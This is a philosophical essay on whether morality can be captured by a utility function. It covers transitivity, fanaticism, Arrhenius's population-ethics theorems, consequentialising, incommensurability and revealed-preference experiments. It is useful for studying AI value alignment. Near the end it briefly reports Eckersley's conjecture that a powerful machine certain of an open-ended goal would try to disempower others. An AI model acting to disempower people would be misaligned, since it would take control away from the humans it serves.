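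The series doesn't need many steps. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) uses pains labelled A to Z and doubles the duration at each step. Pain Z is as mild as a hangnail and lasts 2^25 years, or about 34 million.

To keep both a threshold and transitivity, we must deny the first answer somewhere in the series. Suppose pain runs from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 50. A year at 50 is then worse than a billion years at 49, although a person could barely feel the difference between 50 and 49. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) finds it implausible that such a slight difference could matter so much. Alternatively, extra time could matter less and less once a pain has lasted long enough. Pummer finds this implausible too, since an agony that lasts vastly longer seems vastly worse.

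Temkin argued for many years that we should give up transitivity instead. He suggests that the factors that determine how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. Duration decides which of two almost equally intense pains is worse, but only intensity matters when we compare torture with an itch. Both common answers could then be right, and the lives would form a circle in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

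Giving up transitivity has very serious consequences. Suppose someone choosing among seven cars test-drives two, rejects the worse one, compares the winner with the third, and so on. Without transitivity, a car she rejected early on might be better than the one she ends up with. Giving up transitivity also means giving up the utility function, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers and so no function could represent her ranking. Temkin now says that his earlier claims were too strong. He compares himself to a juggler with several precious and fragile balls who can't keep hold of them all and can't decide which to drop.

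Pummer replies that giving up transitivity would not save the judgement about torture. Ten years of torture are worse than two. If enough extra time always makes up for a slight drop in intensity, then some much longer spell of slightly milder pain is also worse than the two years of torture. So is some even longer spell of pain that is milder still, and so on down to hangnails. Every comparison is with the original two years, so the argument does not rely on transitivity.

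Temkin could answer that extra time makes up for lower intensity when we compare neighbouring pains with each other, but not always when we compare each of them with torture. Even then, the series must contain a threshold where enough pain of one intensity is worse than the two years of torture, but no amount of barely milder pain is. Anyone who thinks hangnails can never outweigh torture has to accept such a threshold, even if it is blurred. Dropping transitivity does not remove it, which seems to me a good reason to keep transitivity and accept the threshold.

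### Caps and tiny chances

A cap limits how much small things can add up to, however many there are. Suppose the total badness of dust specks can approach but never reach a tenth of the badness of fifty years of torture. Each speck then makes things slightly worse, but no number of specks outweighs the torture. A cap on the total value of barely worthwhile lives blocks the repugnant conclusion in the same way.

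Caps also prevent *fanaticism*. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines this as the view that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better, with a matching claim about disasters. Expected utility theory leads to fanaticism if utility has no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, for example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the game is worth more than any finite prize. By the usual calculation, a half chance of playing is worth as much as playing for certain. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from this problem that unbounded utilities are irrational.

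*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid both fanaticism and its opposite. Suppose you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers another swap, for a hundred years at a probability 0.1 per cent lower. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the risk, so each one looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one in a billion trillion chance of working, and you die that night.

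Any theory must treat this case in one of three ways. On a *reckless* theory, every swap is an improvement, and so is the whole series, which trades a certain good for almost certain death. On a *timid* theory, some swap is not an improvement, even though it offers an arbitrarily large gain for a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny transitivity, so that each swap is an improvement but the whole series is not. If we rank gambles by expected value, a theory is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless otherwise. Giving priority to the worse off, or adding variables such as equality, does not by itself limit value.

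Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, though it looks sensible when the devil offers his deals, is harder to accept in other cases. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance wins. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000 lives if the ticket wins, but with a 1 per cent chance that it fails and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. A second redesign saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After a thousand redesigns, a winning ticket has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody. If each redesign is an improvement, so is the whole series. But if saving 1,000 lives already achieves more than 99 per cent of the greatest possible value, a capped function ranks the final machine below the first. With a higher cap, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

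A cap also makes the value of what we do here depend on what happens far away. If many wonderful lives in distant galaxies have already brought the world close to the cap, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's intuition about distant lives. *Evaluating the Infinite* mentions a similar drawback: the value of one more happy life comes to depend on how many others there are. A lower limit on badness is even harder to believe, because it would mean that once there was enough torture in the world, more of it would hardly matter.

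Some philosophers keep value unlimited and ignore very small probabilities instead. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result then depends on how we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is too large to ignore, but those years could go in countless different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we count each way as a separate outcome, we would ignore them all. A more careful version ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, but it too leads to timidity.

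### An impossibility theorem

Sakamoto found a formula that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. It adds a capped total of welfare, which gives some priority to the worse off, to a kind of average, the geometric mean, which drops to zero as soon as anyone's welfare is zero or below. Sakamoto does not recommend it. If one person whose life is neither good nor bad is added to a galaxy of trillions of happy people, the average drops to zero, and if the capped total is already close to its limit, no improvement in the other lives can make up for the loss.

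This kind of failure is not just bad luck. Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no ranking of populations can meet certain short lists of plausible conditions. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out what he considers the simplest, which has four conditions:

- *Quality*: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, whatever its size.
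- *Inequality aversion*: take a group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. For some larger group at the lowest level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups lived at the middle level.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
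- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.

Suppose the population that the quality condition describes is ten billion people at welfare 100. By dominance addition, raising them all to 101 and adding a huge number of people at welfare 1 is no worse. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion implies that then bringing everyone to welfare 2 is no worse either. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better by egalitarian dominance. By transitivity, a huge population at welfare 3 is better than the ten billion at 100, which the quality condition rules out.

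None of the conditions involves a sum, so the result applies to any formula that ranks populations. Adding inputs such as liberty or beauty doesn't help, because the conditions compare populations that are alike in all other respects, and the function still has to rank those. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) discusses how to extend a related theorem to theories in which welfare isn't the only value.

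The easiest condition to give up may be quality, which means accepting the repugnant conclusion. The philosophers J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have defended doing so. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replies with what he calls the *very repugnant conclusion*. Suppose a billion people suffer horribly, at −100, and everyone else has a life at welfare 1. If there are more than 1.1 trillion of these others, this population has a higher total than the ten billion excellent lives. Someone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness could accept the original conclusion and still reject this one.

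Arrhenius's 2011 theorem therefore replaces the quality condition with a weaker one. Roughly, there must be some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives to the world is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living. He proves that no ranking can meet this condition, egalitarian dominance and three others. One rules out an extreme form of the sadistic conclusion. Another says that large benefits to enough people can make up for a slight loss to one person. The third, *non-elitism*, says that it is no worse to bring one person down slightly if this brings enough people up from a lower level to join her. A utilitarian can escape this theorem too by accepting even the very repugnant conclusion, but she then has to accept a billion lives of torment if they come with enough lives that are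 barely worth living.

People who side with Jones will object to inequality aversion instead, because it again lets small gains for many outweigh huge losses for each of a few. In the argument above, ten billion people fall from 101 to 2 so that a vast crowd can rise from 1 to 2. Non-elitism is harder to reject, because the better-off person loses so little. But many such small losses in a row add up to a huge one, just as the small steps in Temkin's series lead from torture to mosquito bites. A threshold would block both arguments, but with the same drawback.

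Eckersley thought instead that software which might help to allocate medical care or control weapons should leave some comparisons open rather than rank every outcome. He shows that at least two comparisons in the circle must stay open, because if only one does, the others settle it by transitivity. In the example above, we might say that levelling everyone down to 2 is neither better nor worse, and that the excellent lives are neither better nor worse than the huge population at 3. This avoids the contradiction, but only by weakening two of the judgements that led to it.

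### Can the patching ever end?

Each repair so far has removed one bad result and produced another. Yudkowsky predicted something like this in *Fake Utility Functions*. He argued that the only process that reliably reproduces all your moral decisions is your own morality, and that any substitute would need "an infinite number of patches". In his example, someone proposes that a superintelligent machine should maximise complexity. When a critic asks about a mother's love for her children, the proposer answers that parental love is complex, so the machine would preserve it. Yudkowsky replies that a machine maximising complexity would look for something more complex. If complexity matters only because it protects parental love, parental love is the real value.

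The same objection applies to the 200-unit penalty for a broken promise, since each refinement would come from a judgement about a new case. But Yudkowsky argues only that the function is complicated. He compares fitting morality into a simple function to compressing a large computer file into ten bits. The file exists even though nobody can compress it that far. Even if a formula needed thousands of terms and people never finished writing it, that would be no reason to think that no correct function exists.

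Showing that no function exists takes an argument like Temkin's or Arrhenius's, in which a set of judgements ranks outcomes in a circle. Adding terms can't make a function fit such a set, but if one of the judgements is false, a function may fit the rest. Simple aggregation meets every condition in the four-part theorem except quality, so it remains available to anyone who can accept the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who can't must reject one of the other three conditions or transitivity, and has to choose which by thinking about the cases, since adding terms to the formula won't show which one is wrong.

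## Can every moral view be written as a utility function?

Most of the formulas so far ranked outcomes by how well people fare in them. A utility function can also represent Ross's duty to keep a promise, although that duty seems different because it concerns what someone does and not what happens afterwards. An outcome can include the act itself, so the function can subtract points for a broken promise just as it can for a headache.

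To *consequentialise* a moral view that is not consequentialist, philosophers look for a ranking of outcomes on which all and only the acts the view permits come out best. James Dreier described the method in 1993, in a passage that Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. We take whatever features of an act the view treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". The 200-unit penalty for a broken promise was a simple case. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible view.

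### One function for each person

A fixed penalty for each broken promise is not enough to capture how most people think about promises. *Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep it. If the utility function subtracts 200 units for every broken promise, it subtracts 400 if Abe keeps his and 200 if he breaks it, so it gives the wrong answer. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the total for two broken promises is always twice the total for one.

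The usual solution is to give each person a separate function. Abe's function might subtract 1,000 units for each promise he breaks and 200 for each promise anyone else breaks, so that keeping his word lowers the total by 400 and breaking it lowers the total by 1,000. Bert's function would subtract 1,000 for each promise Bert breaks and 200 for each one Abe breaks. Defenders of this approach say that Abe has a special responsibility for his own conduct, so he has reason to prefer an outcome that a bystander would think worse.

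The same difficulty arises for one person over time. Suppose that by telling one lie today, Abe could stop himself from telling two next week. If lying is wrong even then, his function must count today's lie as worse than next week's two, and next week those weights must change. A reader commenting on the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* objects that a strict ban on lying therefore needs a new function at almost every moment. Abe can still use his current function to work out what he should do now, but he, Bert and Carl have no single score for deciding which outcome they should all work towards.

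### Why rewrite a moral view?

Portmore's reason is that many people are attracted to utilitarianism's idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but are repelled by its verdicts, such as leaving Jones in the transmitter room. Philippa Foot, who rejected utilitarianism, admitted that she was haunted by the idea that nobody could rightly prefer a worse outcome to a better one. By consequentialising common-sense morality, Portmore hopes to keep the attractive idea without the verdicts. He takes the best outcome to be the one that the agent has most reason to prefer, which need not be the best from everyone's point of view. A father, for example, can reasonably prefer his own child's safety to that of a stranger's child. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore therefore objects to textbooks that treat the two kinds of theory as mutually exclusive.

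Defenders of common-sense morality seem to believe that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds perverse. Dreier wanted to defend them by showing that their view can be rewritten so that they maximise the good like everyone else, but with a different idea of what is good. By 2011 he was arguing that a duty-based view and its rewritten version are the same view in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

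The philosopher Seth Lazar addresses a more practical problem, which is that someone who believes in duties may know what to do when the facts are clear but not when they are uncertain. If we can put a number on how wrong it is for a person to break a promise, we can multiply it by the probability that the person made one.

### Brown's proof

Brown set out to make consequentialising as easy as possible and then showed that it sometimes fails anyway. He defined consequentialism as the view that exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes has all and only the permissible options at the top in every choice. He proved that a moral view fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

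- *Agent neutrality*: which outcomes someone may choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A single ranking requires all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between two options, counting x as at least as good as y if x is permissible when the only alternative is y. This ranking is complete because at least one of the two must be permissible.

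To show that it is also transitive, suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y as z, but x is not as good as z. Then x is wrong when the only alternative is z, so by dominance x is also wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible among the three, x would be wrong in a choice between x and y, which it isn't. So y is wrong too. Z is wrong by the same reasoning, since otherwise y would be wrong in a choice between y and z. All three options would then be wrong, which the second condition rules out.

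Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one outcome Abe breaks his promise and Bert keeps his, and in another Abe keeps his promise and Bert breaks his. Abe must choose the second and Bert the first, so a single ranking would have to put each outcome above the other. Brown considers ranking outcomes relative to each person, but he objects that many combined rankings would then fit equally well, because the view doesn't determine how an outcome as Abe should see it compares with an outcome as Bert should see it. He concludes that there is no single good that both men ought to maximise. This is a serious problem for Dreier, who wanted to say that everybody maximises the good. It is less of a problem for the construction claim, because a separate utility function for each person can still give the right verdicts.

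Moral dilemmas are harder to accommodate. Suppose that breaking a promise is always wrong, and someone has promised Ann to be in London at noon and Bob to be in Paris at the same time. Every option is then wrong. But if the number of options is finite, at least one must have the highest score, so any utility function makes something permissible. Dreier replies that views with such dilemmas aren't plausible. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which each option ranks below another. This correctly makes every option wrong, but no utility function can represent a circular ranking.

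Dominance fails when the ranking of two options depends on a third. On a *satisficing* view, an option is permissible if it is good enough, which in Brown's example means having at least 80 per cent of the welfare of the best option available.

| Options available | Lowest permissible welfare | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100 and 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

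In the first choice, 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong, while in the second both are permissible. No fixed ranking can put 100 above 80 and also rank them equally.

The same thing happens with a view that the philosopher Ted Sider proposed to explain why people may sacrifice themselves even when this does less good overall. On his view, an act is permissible if it maximises either everyone's total welfare or the total for everyone except the agent. Suppose you can give one unit of welfare each to yourself and a stranger, one to the stranger alone, or one to yourself alone. The first two are permissible and the third is wrong. Without the first option, both of the others are permissible. Portmore handles cases like this with two rankings, and counts an act as wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

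### Sen's apple

A choice between two options can reasonably depend on what else is available. In 1993 Amartya Sen described a polite dinner guest who is offered a basket of fruit. He takes an apple if there are two, but nothing if only one is left. Adding a second apple therefore reverses his preference between an apple and nothing, even though he leaves that apple in the basket.

Suppose a man takes an apple when there are two but declines when there is only one, because he avoids taking the last apple. We can fit a utility function to his choices by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes. But if we may always redescribe outcomes in this way, no set of choices could conflict with a utility function. If he preferred tea to coffee on Mondays and coffee to tea on Tuesdays, we could treat Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea as different outcomes too.

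The method becomes empty unless we decide which differences matter. Taking the last apple is plausibly different from taking one of several, because it is bad manners. It is less clear that 80 units of welfare are a worse outcome because somebody could have produced 120. In experiments, people's choices also change with the options on offer, sometimes for reasons that few of them would defend. We can't use the utility function to decide which of these changes are reasonable, because we have to decide that before we know what its inputs are.

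### Lexical priority and the real numbers

A view that puts rights first and welfare second may have no utility function, even if its ranking is complete and transitive and so counts as consequentialist by Brown's definition. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that there may not be enough numbers to represent such a ranking.

Suppose each option has a level of respect for rights, anywhere from 0 to 1, and a level of welfare from 0 to 1. An option with more respect for rights is always better, however small the difference, and welfare only breaks ties. If a utility function scored these options, then at each level of respect the option with full welfare would score higher than the option with none, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because everything at a higher level of respect must score more than everything below it. Each gap would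 contain at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers, so we would need at least as many different fractions as levels of respect. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a continuous line has more points than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent this view.

The problem goes away if the higher value comes in whole steps. Suppose the number of lies matters first, and welfare again runs from 0 to 1. We can then score each option by its welfare minus 2 for each lie, so any option with no lies scores at least 0 and any option with one lie scores at most −1.

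This works only while the results are certain. A one-in-five chance of telling a lie lowers the expected score by 0.4, so a gain of 0.5 in welfare would justify it, even though no amount of welfare was supposed to justify a lie. Giving honesty strict priority over welfare in gambles violates the continuity axiom. We could make the penalty infinite, but then a 1 per cent chance of lying would be as bad as a 99 per cent chance, since both have an expected value of minus infinity. Peterson avoids this by using the *hyperreals*, a number system in which some infinite numbers are larger than others. We could also give each option a pair of numbers and compare the second numbers only when the first are tied. Both methods treat the 99 per cent chance as worse, but under both, the slightest chance of a lie outweighs everything else.

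### Absolute bans under risk

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) turned this into an objection to absolute bans. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be unaware of the danger. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but permissible to kill a murderer to save his victims. How sure do we have to be that the skier is a murderer before we may shoot him?

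If any chance that the skier is innocent rules out shooting him, we can never defend anyone by force, since we are never completely certain that an attacker is guilty. A similar ban on punishing the innocent would empty every prison. If the ban on shooting applies only when we are certain that the skier is innocent, it will practically never apply. That seems to leave a threshold, such as permitting shooting if the chance that he is innocent is less than 5 per cent.

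Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 8 per cent, so shooting both is wrong if we treat the two shots as one act. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a popular version of a 2010 paper by Michael Huemer, raises the problem of risk against every theory on which one kind of reason is infinitely more important than another. These include John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures as well as theories of absolute rights.

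Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that rights protect people one at a time. Each skier can demand that we be sure enough about him, but nobody has a claim based on the two risks added together, so both shots are permissible, even as a pair. This removes the contradiction, but it also permits shooting a hundred such skiers despite a 98 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person. Someone who believes that rights belong to individuals may accept that, much as we accept that a court that convicts thousands of people will convict some of them wrongly.

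Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that some followers of Kant would reject the calculation. They judge an act by the principle on which the agent acts, not by its possible results and their probabilities. On their view, an act either fulfils a duty or fails to, so it can't have a 4 per cent chance of being a violation. The person aiming at the skier still needs to know how much evidence the right principle requires.

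### Neither better, worse nor equal

The views discussed so far mostly give a definite verdict on each pair of options. Completeness also fails if some pairs have no verdict. In the earlier choice between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more to reach the age of sixty, many people would say that neither is better. It doesn't follow that they are equally good. If they were, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, but giving each new reader a free dictionary doesn't seem to make teaching better than the longer lives. This *small-improvement argument* suggests that neither original option is better than, worse than or equal to the other.

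Joseph Raz called such options *incommensurable*. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that reason doesn't determine which of them to choose, though the choice may matter a great deal. He also thought that some values depend on our refusing to exchange them. A man who would give up a friend for the right sum of money doesn't understand friendship. But Raz did not conclude that friendship is worth more than money. Someone who does understand friendship might reasonably take a well-paid job abroad, knowing that he will lose touch with some friends.

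Ruth Chang argues that some of these options can be compared because they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the more creative artist, and a slightly better Mozart wouldn't change that. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, dreadful painter. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. If so, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too, even though none of the usual three relations holds between them.

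Her argument depends on small steps, like the argument from torture to hangnails, and a critic can deny that every step preserves comparability. Another reply is that one of the two really is better, or they are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. A complete utility function could then exist without anyone knowing what it is. John Broome suggests that the word "better" is vague. There may be no fact about exactly when a painter stops being worse than Mozart, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. These explanations are hard to tell apart because people would hesitate in much the same way under each of them.

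### Using many functions at once

If some options can't be ranked, we can use a set of utility functions instead of one. One option counts as better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher score. In the charity example, suppose each new reader is worth w and each person who reaches sixty is worth 1 − w. We allow every value of w from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of choosing one.

Teaching two people scores between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on w, and so does enabling two people to reach sixty. The longer lives score higher when w is 0.4 and the teaching scores higher when w is 0.6, so neither is better. Adding dictionaries worth 0.1 doesn't give the same ranking under every function either. But teaching four people scores at least 1.6, while the longer lives score at most 1.2. Teaching four is therefore better, because it ranks higher under every function.

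Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness in 1962. Later theorists showed that, with suitable versions of the other axioms, a person's preferences among gambles can be represented by a set of utility functions. The person ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility. The differences among the functions might reflect incommensurable values, parity or ignorance, and the set doesn't show which. The set also has sharp boundaries that the person's judgements probably lack, since nothing about reading and long life makes a weight of 0.4 acceptable and 0.39 unacceptable.

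Incomplete rankings can represent some views that complete ones can't. Suppose we call one option worse than another only if it has less than 80 per cent of the other's welfare, and otherwise leave them unranked. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, we get exactly Brown's satisficing view. Brown doesn't count this as a successful representation, because different incomplete rankings give the same verdicts. For example, we can call two outcomes with the same welfare equally good or incommensurable without changing which acts are permissible.

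### A money pump against gaps

The usual argument for completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences can lead her to give something up for nothing. Suppose the director of a charity has a grant to teach two people to read and give each of them a dictionary. A donor offers to swap it for a grant that will help two people reach sixty. She thinks neither grant is better, so she may accept. The donor then offers to swap the second grant for one that teaches two people to read without dictionaries. Again she thinks neither is better, so she may accept. If she makes both swaps, she loses the dictionaries and gains nothing.

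This is weaker than the money pump against circular preferences, in which the victim wants every swap and the trader can count on her to make them. The director doesn't want either swap and can refuse both. She can also protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. Under this rule, if she accepts the first swap, she must refuse the second.

Critics object that this makes her choice depend on the past. Another director with the same values, who had held the second grant from the beginning, could accept the donor's last offer. The critics see no reason for the first director to refuse it, since both now face the same future. Whether the money pump works depends on whether a rational person may consider what she gave up earlier. Many decision theorists say she may not, but it would be odd to use that claim against Ross, who thought that a past promise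 can make an act right.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley, who wanted to leave some comparisons between populations open, also offered an alternative function that gives the probability that one outcome is better than another. For example, a hospital's software might treat plan A as 70 per cent likely to be better than plan B.

Assigning probabilities to our judgements about populations can't remove the conflict between them, and Eckersley proved how much doubt must remain. The simplest of Arrhenius's theorems rests on a circle of four judgements, at least one of which must be false in any complete and transitive ranking. Their chances of being wrong must therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one judgement must have a chance of 25 per cent or more. For a circle of n judgements, the minimum is 1/n. Longer circles allow more confidence in each step, which may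 be why the long series from torture to hangnails is so persuasive.

We still have to act when the ranking doesn't settle which option is better. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human supervisor, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good, and he admits that none is ideal. If the ranking is expressed in probabilities, a machine could choose the option most likely to be best when its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for help. He conjectures that a powerful machine certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disempower others, while one uncertain of its goal would usually leave them alone.

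Choosing at random has a danger like the one the charity director faced. Suppose we start with a huge population at welfare 3 and leave open how it compares with ten billion people at welfare 100. A random choice might then replace the huge population with the ten billion. Raising the ten billion to 101 and adding a crowd at welfare 1 makes things no worse. If we also leave open whether to move everyone to 2, another random choice might do that. Everyone in the huge population is now worse off than at the start. A machine that chose at random would need something like the director's rule, so it would have to keep a record of what it had given up.

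### What would a perfect fit prove?

If Abe's function gives the right verdict on everything he might do, Dreier would say that Abe's belief in duties and his belief in the function are the same belief. Schroeder thinks this view can't be combined with Portmore's case for consequentialising. Portmore hopes to make common-sense morality more attractive by adding the idea that we are always permitted to bring about the best outcome. But if "best" only means "most worthy of choice", as Dreier suspects, that idea is a truism, and adding it can't make common-sense morality more attractive.

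We can also easily restate utilitarianism as a non-consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialising turns it into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. We could make it a religious theory by assuming instead that God wills us to maximise happiness. All three versions give the same verdicts for different reasons, so someone who stopped believing in God would have to abandon only the religious one.

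A single score can also hide distinctions. Schroeder describes acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. Many people who believe in duties would say that this has a good result but is still wrong. A utility function has to rank it below every permissible act, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity, which is wrong for different reasons.

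In health economics, for example, researchers often compare treatments by the number of *disability-adjusted life years* they avert, a measure that combines early death and illness. In 1996 Christopher Murray, who helped to develop the measure, proposed adjusting it for ethical values only where there was a considered consensus. He cited much evidence that people care how health is distributed, but he left distribution out because the evidence on how they care was conflicting. An economist can always add distribution to the formula, as the consequentialiser says, but Schroeder complains that the simple sum becomes the default and officials use the results without noticing that distribution is missing.

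Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, doubts that the ranking's verdicts would match the original theory's. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which a gangster pays for his coffee, but not because he owes the money. For Aristotle and Kant, as Hurley reads them, the gangster does the right thing but does not act rightly, because he does it for the wrong reasons. A ranking that only records whether he pays will miss this. We can add his reasons to the outcome, so that the best outcome is the one in which he pays because it is just. But then we have copied Aristotle's whole theory into the ranking, and we need that theory to determine which outcome is best.

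Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, thinks the method undermines its own appeal. Suppose that pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. To count the push as wrong, the consequentialiser treats the killing itself as so bad that it outweighs the net gain of four lives. But according to Muñoz, the idea that we may always produce the best outcome is attractive only if we think of acts as ways of producing results. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, even when killing leaves fewer people dead, no longer thinks of acts that way.

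Portmore answers that we have independent judgements about what people ought to prefer, so we needn't invent the ranking to fit the verdicts. If a rescuer can save only one of two groups from drowning, and my child is in the smaller one, I ought to prefer that he saves the smaller group, even if he ought to save the larger. Likewise, Abe's responsibility for his own promises gives him a reason to prefer keeping his word, whether or not we have decided that breaking it would be wrong. Portmore can also agree with Kant about why killing the man on the footbridge is wrong. The man's value as a person gives us a reason to prefer an outcome in which we don't use him, and this preference makes the killing wrong.

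Ross thought this gets the order backwards, and that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong. That dispute may never be settled, but if the ranking is independent of the verdicts, the two can conflict. Suppose a mother has a duty to hand her guilty daughter over to the police, but ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. Portmore must then revise one of these judgements to make them agree, and he may have to give up the duty. Dreier's recipe would keep the duty by changing the ranking, but a ranking we change whenever it disagrees with a verdict can't explain why the verdict is right.

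## Do people's moral judgements behave as if they maximised a function?

As Sen's apple shows, a utility function can fit any choices if we may redescribe the options as we go along. To test whether people's judgements fit one, researchers must fix the options in advance and then look for contradictions. Economists do this with shoppers by changing prices and watching what people buy. The same test works for moral choices if something can serve as a price, such as how much a gift costs the giver or how many people a sacrifice would save.

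### Two choices that contradict each other

Suppose a student has 60 tokens to share with a stranger. Each token is worth 1 point if she keeps it and 2 points to the stranger if she passes it on. She keeps 50 and passes on 10, so she gets 50 points and the stranger gets 20. The experimenter then swaps the values, so each token is worth 2 points to her and 1 to the stranger. This time she keeps 10 tokens and passes on 50, so she gets 20 points and the stranger gets 50.

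Either choice makes sense by itself, but no utility function that rises with both people's points can fit the two together. Before the swap, she could have had 20 points for herself and 50 for the stranger using only 45 tokens, with 15 left over to get more points for either of them. She chose the 50–20 split instead, so it must score higher for her. After the swap, the 50–20 split would have needed only 45 tokens, but she chose 20–50, so that split must score higher than 50–20, which contradicts the first choice.

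Longer series of choices can contain the same kind of contradiction. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions in series of any length. Suppose someone picks A when she could have had B, B when she could have had C, and so on down to Z. GARP requires that she never picks Z when she could have had A with something left over.

Anyone who maximises a utility function of this kind will obey GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. According to *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), his theorem is that some continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits a person's choices if and only if the choices obey GARP. The person need not have such a function in her head, and many different functions may fit the same choices. The theorem also assumes that more is better. Without that assumption,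 a function that scores every option equally would fit any choices, because every option would maximise it.

The token problems come from an experiment by Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*. They gave 176 economics students eight or eleven problems each, varying the number of tokens and their values, and paid them for one problem picked at random. Eighteen students contradicted themselves, but a small adjustment to the budgets would have removed the contradiction for all except three. If the students had chosen at random, 78 per cent of those with eight problems and 95 per cent of those with eleven would have contradicted themselves.

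The students were consistent in very different ways. Forty kept everything. Twenty-five always divided the tokens so that they and the stranger got equal points, which maximises the smaller payoff, as Rawls's rule requires. Only eleven gave every token to the person it was worth more to, as simple aggregation requires. The other 100 fell between these patterns.

The assumption that more is better didn't hold for everyone. Andreoni and Miller also gave 34 of the students fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the stranger, and let them choose a single value for all the tokens, from 0 to 10 cents each. Eight students sometimes chose less than 10 cents, giving up money to reduce the stranger's payment. An egalitarian might do the same on principle. A person can fail GARP when her only departure from the theory is that she cares about something the experimenter left out.

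### The war dilemma

Twenty years later, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied the test to judgements about deaths in war. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine that country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, millions of soldiers from both sides will die but almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities, B will surrender sooner, so more civilians and fewer soldiers will die. A can also do some of each. They then asked participants to pick the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

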